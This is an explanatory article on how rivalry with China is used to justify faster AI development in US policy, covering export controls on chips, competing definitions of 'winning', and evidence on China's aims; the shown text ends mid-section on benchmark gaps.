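# The US-China race argument in AI policy: how it is used to justify rapid development, and who gains power from it

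## What is the AI race argument, and where did it come from?

The AI race argument is the claim that rivalry with China requires the United States to develop artificial intelligence faster, with more state support or fewer restrictions on the companies that build it. American executives, officials and campaigners have made versions of this claim since 2017. It now accompanies proposals on subjects as different as copyright, power plants and computer chip exports.

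Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, gave one of the shortest versions of the race argument in January 2025. *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that he was taking out a full-page ad in The Washington Post on January 21, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, to tell the new president that "America must win the AI war."

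The advertisement directed readers to an open letter on Scale AI's website. Wang wrote that Chinese models had trailed American ones by more than a year in 2023 but no longer did. He also wrote, without citing a source, that China's government outspent America's about ten to one on putting AI to use. He made five requests of Trump. The first was for the government to spend more on AI and shift the money towards data and computing power. He also asked for a review of regulations affecting the AI workforce, for federal agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2027, and for an energy plan aimed at the cheapest electricity in the world. Finally, he asked for sector-by-sector regulation, with federal standards for safety testing of the most advanced systems, though he told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

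Several of these requests, such as the one that federal agencies put their data in order, could be judged without reference to China. Presenting them as part of a war is an example of framing, which means describing an issue so that some considerations stand out and others are overlooked. Here, the framing emphasizes speed over cost, privacy and the choice of contractor. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, note that opinion makers use such language to justify new investments and policies, and that a perceived arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety. A framing can still be accurate, and Albergotti thought it would be "a huge mistake" to dismiss ideas like Wang's as self-interested hype.

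### Firms, states and a finish line

People use the word "race" for at least three situations. Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. States compete for wealth, influence and military strength, all of which AI may affect. And some people believe in a race with a finish line, where one side's AI becomes so powerful that the contest is over for good.

The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), describes two "barely controlled" races, one among perhaps five companies and the other between the two superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who argues that in practice companies, most of them American, are racing each other to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. If he is right, American labs hurry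 largely because of other American labs, and a policy that speeds them all up equally would not relieve that pressure.

The idea that the race has a finish line depends on the concept of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Believers usually expect this lead to come from AGI or from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The lead would have to grow very quickly, or the runner-up could catch up before the leader used it. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society is a critic who accepts that the competition with China is real. His *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the resulting doctrine as the belief that the first to cross the line wins permanently, so the only rational course is to accelerate as much as possible and deny China as many chips as possible.

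The case for speed depends on which of these situations someone has in mind. In an ordinary economic rivalry, second place is tolerable; countries that electrified late still got electric light. If there is a finish line, second place could mean permanent subjection, and almost any sacrifice to go faster begins to look justified. Evidence for one kind of competition is therefore weak evidence for another. A good, cheap Chinese model shows that Chinese firms compete, but not that a finish line exists or that the Chinese government is trying to reach one.

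### From Beijing's plan to "global AI dominance"

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The Council set three goals, quoted here from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Chinese AI was to be "in step with globally advanced levels" by 2020, "some technologies and applications" were to lead the world by 2025, and China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a "first-mover advantage". It also admitted that China lacked major original results in theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and asked for AI development to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable".

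The plan's translators read it differently. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers called it "not a moonshot" and compared it to a list for Santa. He thought its main concerns were domestic, such as the healthcare costs of an ageing population, and that it was a mistake to see it merely as a ploy for world domination. In the same brief, Elsa Kania stressed that China's leaders saw AI as a core part of international competition, that they intended to pass civilian advances to the military, and that China might surpass the United States.

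Washington mostly adopted the second reading. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries" by 2030, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Schmidt took the dates from the Chinese plan but presented its targets as forecasts. His wording was also stronger than the Council's, which had claimed only "some technologies and applications" for 2025. At the same event he said he expected the American lead to last about five more years, Breaking Defense (2017) reported. He disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is not simply a weapon. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, compared the competition to the space race instead. He wanted the federal government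 to respond at its highest levels, as it had after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite.

Within months, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used the argument in a dispute about privacy. On April 10, 2018, he testified before the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what sort of regulation would not help. According to VentureBeat, Zuckerberg replied that companies should obtain special consent for features such as face recognition, but that Americans still had to be able to innovate there, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Fortune (2018) reported that when Senator Dan Sullivan invited him to agree that only America could have produced a company like Facebook, Zuckerberg started to praise Chinese internet companies, and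 Sullivan laughed and told him that he was supposed to say yes.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI turned the argument into official policy recommendations. The commission, created by Congress and chaired by Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI firms, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

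The arms race argument has been used to resist regulation and to seek state support over much the same period. Schmidt was already asking for government action in 2017, and the commission's 2021 list consists largely of requests for state support. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, separates the two uses a little too sharply. In its account, from the mid-2010s industry mainly used the argument to resist regulation, and an "AI arms race 2.0" brought direct investment, subsidies and export controls only in the two years or so before 2025.

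In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration acted on part of that list by restricting China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. It used export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain technology abroad. The government can refuse to grant one. Chips are a convenient point of control because training a leading model takes thousands of them, and a rival cannot copy a chip as easily as a research paper or software.

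Transformer attributes the policy partly to the belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. How large a part that belief played in 2022 is hard to tell, since the controls also had a plain military rationale and came a month before the release of ChatGPT. Its influence is clearer afterwards. The news site Axios reported in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials had come back to China, and that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded CSET, where several officials behind the controls had worked.)

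Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that the leading labs had also moved, over about two years, from promising benefits for all humanity to warning of what an adversary might do with the same technology. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, urged Congress to fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. This wording assumes that there is a clear point at which a state has acquired AGI, as there is with a bomb.

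Trump kept the race argument but changed what counts as winning. On his first day in office he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and three days later he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Some of his advisers doubted that AGI was near; Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction". David Sacks, who became the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the United States would win if "the world runs on the American technology stack". This definition makes the race a contest over diffusion, the spread and everyday use of AI, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 takes the same approach. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the new priority as exporting American chips, data storage and models around the world.

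Someone who expects the AI race to have a finish line has reason to keep chips out of China. Sacks argued instead that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have every incentive to make its own. Both positions assume that America must beat China, so that assumption alone cannot settle which chip policy is right.

### The first warning about race talk

Academics began criticizing this language soon after the American reaction to Beijing's plan. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a paper dated November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. They still thought the story reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions and competition among companies for a small pool of researchers.

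The story could do harm even if nobody is racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines that draws on their paper, explains that developers and officials come to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and drop them. It adds that research turns from a shared project into a fierce competition, which makes safety precautions and dialogue less likely. An official who believes in the race will count a six-month safety review as six months lost to China. A scientist may hesitate to share a method for preventing accidents with a colleague in Beijing.

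Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that an actual race could also lead to corner-cutting on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict. A developer who stops to test may lose to one who does not, and a government that expects a rival's victory to be permanent has a motive to sabotage or attack the rival's project before it succeeds.

The race narrative might also produce the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if the narrative takes hold, China may feel compelled to join even if it is not racing now. Werner argues that Chinese leaders can hear what American executives tell Washington, and that if those leaders came to believe the loser faces permanent subjugation, they would have every reason to catch up or to stop the leader. These arguments rest on incentives, and there is little direct evidence for them. Transformer reports an anecdote from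 a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that Washington's talk of a race for "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who advocate safety guardrails.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's position has since hardened. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways remains one.

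### Two fears about power

Both sides of this debate worry about power concentration, the gathering of economic, political or military control in few hands, but they differ over whose control worries them.

Advocates of faster AI development in America argue that it protects people from domination by China's authoritarian government. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, argues that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power among nations, so the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned in 2024 that if China took the lead, it would force foreign companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons.

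Others fear the power that an American victory would give to whoever controls the winning AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a decisive strategic advantage as something that any actor, "state, company, etc.", could use to take control over others. Those others need not be foreigners, since an AI that could overwhelm a foreign army could presumably also help its owner overwhelm opponents at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that even a superintelligence under full human control might concentrate enough power to destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. The AI Now Institute describes a nearer-term risk that doesn't require superintelligence, in which companies become "too strategically important" to fail and can treat any demand for accountability as a threat to the national interest. Werner noticed something similar in Altman's writing, where "we" seemed to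 mean both the United States and Altman.

Both fears, in their extreme forms, rest on the premise that advanced AI could let its holder dominate everyone else. Anyone who accepts this has some reason to worry about the US government and American AI companies as well as the Chinese government. An advocate of racing can agree and still prefer an American winner, because elections, courts and a free press restrain power in the United States far more than anything restrains the Chinese Communist Party. But that reply works only if those restraints would still bind an actor with so large a lead, and *The Manhattan Trap* gives reason to doubt that they would.

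## How does the argument get from rivalry with China to faster development?

People who agree that America should beat China at AI can still disagree about whether building AI faster is the way to do it. To get from the rivalry to a policy of speed, an advocate needs roughly these steps:

1. China is a serious competitor in AI, or soon could be.
2. A lead in AI brings large benefits to the country that holds it, or prevents large harms.
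3. If the United States built more slowly or under stricter rules, its lead would shrink.
4. China would not slow down in return.
5. So the United States should go faster, with more state support or fewer restrictions.

The first four are claims of fact, and different evidence would disprove each one. China would not be a serious competitor if a shortage of chips or money kept its developers years behind. If its government wanted AI mainly for factories and hospitals and was not trying to reach AGI, only the versions of the argument that depend on AGI would fail.

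A lead would be worth little if followers could copy each advance within months, or if armies and economies adopted AI so slowly that a head start in research made no practical difference. A lead also would not prevent harm if its holder could not control the AI it had built.

The claim that rules shrink the US lead would be wrong if the rules delayed developers only slightly, or if the lead depended mainly on something else, such as the supply of chips. Some restrictions might even lengthen the lead. A law requiring AI companies to guard their models against theft would burden them, but it would also keep China from stealing their work.

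The claim that China will not slow down would be wrong if the two countries reached an agreement that both could verify, or if Beijing chose to slow down for its own reasons. An American slowdown might also hardly change the gap if Chinese labs advance largely by copying American ones, because they would have less to copy.

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. Faster development has drawbacks, such as a higher chance of serious accidents, and the premises don't establish that a longer lead is worth them. A country with a comfortable lead could also give up some of it to develop AI more carefully. And the United States can widen its lead by holding China back as well as by developing AI faster.

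Advocates have given at least three answers to the question of what America should lead in.

### The first to superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who later started an investment fund based on his forecasts. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night. If they worked on weapons, he says, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and a country one to three years behind would be helpless.

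His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner must also claim that superintelligence would let its owner disarm a nuclear power. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. Nobody has built such systems, and he concedes that unknown frictions could slow things down, but he argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require "godlike" advances. An advocate doesn't need to be certain of this,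 because even a modest chance of permanent subjection would be a strong reason to avoid coming second. But the same reasoning also counts strongly against rushing if there is a modest chance of losing control of superintelligence.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner did not think that China was close. He rated the best Chinese models as equal to those of second-tier American labs. His worry was what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and he gave three reasons to expect it to catch up:

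- China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, which by his estimate cost only two to three times as much for the same performance.
- Over the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest AI data centres more than chips would.
- American labs had such poor security that China could simply steal their key methods, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger.

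The risk of theft complicates the case for speed. If China can steal whatever American labs discover, a lab that speeds up without securing itself speeds up China too. The most urgent demand in *Situational Awareness* is therefore to tighten security at the labs. Aschenbrenner also wanted the largest data centres built in the United States and praised the export controls on chips.

He also presents the lead as a means to safety. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical point to make sure they could control their systems. A country two years ahead could do that and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop. He thinks a treaty could not solve this problem, because a government that secretly broke it could gain a decisive lead within months, and each side would expect the other to try. He proposes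 that America first make it clear that it will win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

This position is more careful than "go faster" because it favors speed now so that America can slow down later. It depends on American leaders recognizing when to stop and then actually stopping, and on China accepting defeat peacefully. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous" while the outcome is still undecided, and he means the offer partly to prevent a last attempt at sabotage.

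In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay with later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to treat AI increasingly as a security matter, but it loosened export controls.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente" strategy and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. As Transformer summarizes the plan, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the chips needed to build it. The allies would then offer to share AI's economic benefits with authoritarian countries that became liberal democracies, while the others would face a military strengthened by AI.

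Amodei's terms are harder for Beijing to accept than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner would leave the Communist Party in power in China, whereas Amodei's entente, on this summary, would require it to give up its system of government. A Chinese leader who took the entente seriously would have more reason to race, or to sabotage the country in the lead, than one who expected to be left alone.

Some opponents, such as Tegmark in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argue that the strategy would harm American national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The most direct objection to the premises is that if nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, the first country to build one will also be the first to have an accident. A lead is then worth having only if it leaves enough time to solve the control problem.

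### A world that runs on American technology

The "technology stack" that David Sacks wants the world to run on is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models. On this view, AI is more like electricity or the internet than the atomic bomb, and the country that supplies everyone else gains power.

The argument relies on the difficulty of switching suppliers. Developers who learn to write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, and companies that build products on an American model would have to rebuild them to switch to another. Sales also pay for research into the next generation of chips. If America refuses to sell, Chinese companies must buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which gives those chipmakers the income and users they need to improve and could let them compete with Nvidia in other countries.

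In 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argued to Trump in person that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

Supporters of this version don't have to claim that the race has a finish line, so their premise about the value of a lead is easier to believe. This version also supports less drastic measures, because a country that loses market share can win it back.

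The argument's weak point is that China must be willing to depend on American chips. Lutnick's remark about addiction offended Chinese officials because it recalled the nineteenth-century opium trade. They told developers to avoid the chips he was talking about, and Phenomenal World reports that a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of any Nvidia chips. A government that already wants its own chip industry may use American chips only while it builds a replacement. In that case America would supply the computing power without gaining lasting influence.

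### The military that adopts AI fastest

A third group of advocates thinks mainly about war. Transformer reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, has described the choice as "either: we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Scale AI's Alexandr Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that victory would go to the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". He added that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States.

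In this version of the argument, having the best model matters less than how quickly soldiers can use a good one. An army might leave an excellent system unused because its data are disorganized, its officers don't trust the system, or its purchasing rules take five years to satisfy. The Gulf War arguably supports this version better than Aschenbrenner's, because the coalition won with guided munitions, better tank sights and early stealth aircraft that its forces already had and knew how to use.

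The military argument most directly supports faster purchasing, better data and more training for the armed forces. It gives much less support to loosening the rules on consumer chatbots, hiring software or copyright, because those rules have little effect on how fast the Pentagon adopts AI. The argument could also prove wrong in the field. If hastily adopted systems picked the wrong targets or failed under attack, the slower and more careful military would have the advantage.

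### Should America sell China the chips?

The three versions lead to different policies on advanced AI chips.

| What winning means | Chips for China | Chips for other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching superintelligence with a lead that no rival can close | Withhold them | Keep the largest data centres in the United States |
| Having most of the world build on American technology | Sell them, perhaps holding back the newest | Sell as widely as possible |
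| Having the armed forces that use AI best | Withhold them from anyone who might supply China's military | Sell to allies, with checks on resale |

Anthropic and the Biden administration favored restricting exports. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and has called for tighter controls. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

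Nvidia opposed export controls, calling them "misguided" and saying that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. Other companies were slow to adopt this view. Phenomenal World found that no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025. By September, Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, was telling a Washington audience that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but that the industry must not miss its chance to spread American technology.

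The Trump administration has acted on both views. In April 2025 it halted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. The H20 is well below Nvidia's best, but it is good at inference, which means running a trained model. In May the administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and in July it let H20 sales resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the resumption "a strategic misstep that endangers the United States' economic and military edge" in a letter to Lutnick.

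Until January 2026, officials presumed that they would refuse a licence to sell the more powerful H200 to China. Under a rule that took effect on January 15, they began to judge each application on its merits, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers had to certify that there were enough chips for American buyers, have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and check who would use them, including anyone using them over the internet. The supply condition makes sense because, when chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one that an American developer can't buy, so exports could directly slow American development.

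By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Approval did not always lead to a sale. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

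Selling computing power to Chinese companies is easy to defend as a way to spread American technology, but hard to defend if the goal is to reach superintelligence first. People whose concern is military would judge the sales by whether computing power bought by a Chinese internet company ends up helping the Chinese army.

### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had already told exporters in May that they still needed licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in China, even when the chips were going to other countries (BIS 2026). Renting was harder to police, and Representative Michael Lawler had told Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover it.

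The problem became a scandal in November, when attention turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. On November 16 the administration released a remote-access rule that took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

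Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equal to about 760 of them. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, though most American-owned buyers there are exempt.

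Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. People who fear a Chinese lead in AI itself reason this way. Yet in the same rule officials formally repealed most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. In one sentence of its announcement, BIS (2026) promised both to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep sensitive technology from those who would use it against the United States.

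Officials disagreed publicly about the policy. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had accused Lutnick's department of acting too late on Megaspeed, and BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China and said, "I understand both sides of it," according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Four days after the rule's release, Bessent said no further restrictions were needed. Members of both houses of Congress wanted more, including the power to review licences themselves.

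### Why one slogan fits both sides

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified at a Senate hearing called "Protecting America's AI Advantage". Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened it by saying that "our national security was jeopardized", and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang also appealed to national security. In his written testimony, he called it imperative that America "win the global AI competition" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His first principle was that the world's AI should run on American technology, and his second was that America should always get the best chips first and have the most of them.

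"Winning" the AI race has no agreed meaning. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning would look like. People can therefore cite the need to beat China in support of almost any policy they can connect to American strength, including policies that contradict each other.

People who cite the race with China disagree about whether to sell it chips, and much of that disagreement is about timing. Selling a chip to China gives a Chinese developer more computing power now. It also takes a customer away from Huawei and sends money to Nvidia, but those effects build up over many years. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 should therefore care mostly about the computing power and refuse to sell, while someone who expects decades of ordinary competition has more reason to care about the chip industry, and so to sell.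 Both positions are rational and may be sincere, and a person could move from one to the other just by changing their forecast.

The other disagreement is about what controls achieve. Phenomenal World argues that the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model impressed the industry in January 2025, shows that controls aren't stopping China. Either the controls worked and DeepSeek managed without the banned chips, or they failed and it got the chips illegally. The article says it matters less which explanation is true, but the difference matters a great deal for policy. If DeepSeek succeeded through better engineering, tighter controls may add little, whereas if it relied on smuggled chips, better enforcement might help. Controls could also slow a rival without stopping it, and Aschenbrenner thinks a delay of a year or two could be decisive.

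Chinese commentators agree with Sacks's prediction that controls would strengthen Chinese chipmakers. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) cites experts who say that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. This is weak evidence, since the newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, which wants the controls to end. Better evidence would be how many good chips Huawei can make, how much Chinese developers still pay to get American ones, and whether developers who lose access fall further behind.

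## Is China racing the United States to superintelligence, and how close is it?

Hardly anyone disputes that Chinese companies compete hard in AI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading developers in the United States and "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the competition among Chinese firms brutal. Whether the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States is a separate question.

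Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government can have different goals. A founder may want to build AGI while the officials who regulate the company want better factories. China's crowded AI market is weak evidence against a state-run race, since a government racing to build AGI would have reason to merge the dozens of labs that now compete for scarce chips and engineers.

### Is the strong race story American?

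Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that China competes in AI, but that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world for good. He concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win (reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*), and says the story does not match how people in China describe AI competition.

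Even if Americans were the only people warning of a Chinese superintelligence project, they could still be right, especially if the project were secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case therefore depends on what the Chinese government writes and does.

Transformer reviewed the main documents and largely agrees with him, but its article is not independent support because its author has written a paper with him. The most comprehensive statement of China's strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ initiative, it aims to get industries to use a technology. Its most urgent priorities are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems.

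The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed to any approach. An advocate of racing could fairly reply that a country explores the paths to AGI before it picks one. The phrase is evidence that China is interested in AGI, but it is poor evidence that China is rushing to build it, because it sets no date, whereas the State Council gave a date for each of its three goals in 2017.

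Translation adds to the uncertainty about China's aims. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests software with many uses more than a machine that rivals human minds. The term can carry either meaning, so translating it the same way every time may overstate or understate a Chinese writer's ambitions.

Other official statements fit the modest reading better. In the state newspaper People's Daily, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which made countries richer by coming into wide use. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

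Beijing's actions on chips are better evidence of whether it is racing than its written statements. A state that wanted to build AGI quickly would need to concentrate a large amount of computing power in one project, and the publication Transformer found no concerted move to do so. In 2025, China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would want every good chip it could get, so the ban makes more sense as part of a slower plan to become self-sufficient.

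### The evidence on the other side

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI. Transformer plays this down by noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Much of that money will presumably pay for ordinary cloud services.

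Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI requires. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. If the Chinese government agreed, its push for AGI might look like a robotics programme, and Americans who counted only chips could miss it.

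Talk of superintelligence may be spreading in China too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* casts doubt on the idea that China is racing, but cites an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence" as a sign to the contrary. How much this matters depends on who is talking, because an executive who needs investors has different reasons to use the word than a member of the Politburo.

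The Chinese state has also acted in ways that fit a race. Reuters reported that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns, and the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites both. These actions suggest that Beijing values AI and wants to protect what its researchers know. But it might do the same for any major industry, so neither is strong evidence of a plan to reach superintelligence first.

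Greg Levesque, who runs the intelligence company Strider Technologies, is more certain. "It's very clear they view this as an existential race," he told defence reporters, according to George Washington University. He was discussing a report that counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. That much construction shows that China wants to compete, but building spread across so many sites does not look like one central project.

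Beijing might be hiding its intentions. The Manhattan Project was secret, and Chinese leaders have a motive for silence, since announcing a superintelligence project would probably bring tighter chip controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows for this possibility when it says that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". But someone who suspects a secret plan can treat either an announcement or silence as confirmation, so documents can't settle the matter. The suspicion has to rest on evidence that is harder to hide, such as data centres, electricity use and the movements of researchers.

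Advocates of racing also have a reply that does not depend on secrets. In 2024, Aschenbrenner feared that Beijing would start racing once it understood what AGI could do, but he did not claim that it already was. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, unintentionally gives this fear some support. She told Transformer that betting everything on AGI would make little sense for Chinese labs because they have fewer advanced chips and less money, while China's industrial base and data suit a strategy of spreading AI through the economy. If these shortages explain China's restraint, China could start racing once they end. A race could therefore begin later even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the present, and the important question would then be how far behind China was.

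### How far behind are Chinese models?

Someone who followed AI benchmarks could have concluded in October 2026 that China had almost caught up with the United States, and in December that it had fallen well behind.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, estimated that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was 9% in May and averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of a global ranking in agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task in many steps with little supervision. By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily.

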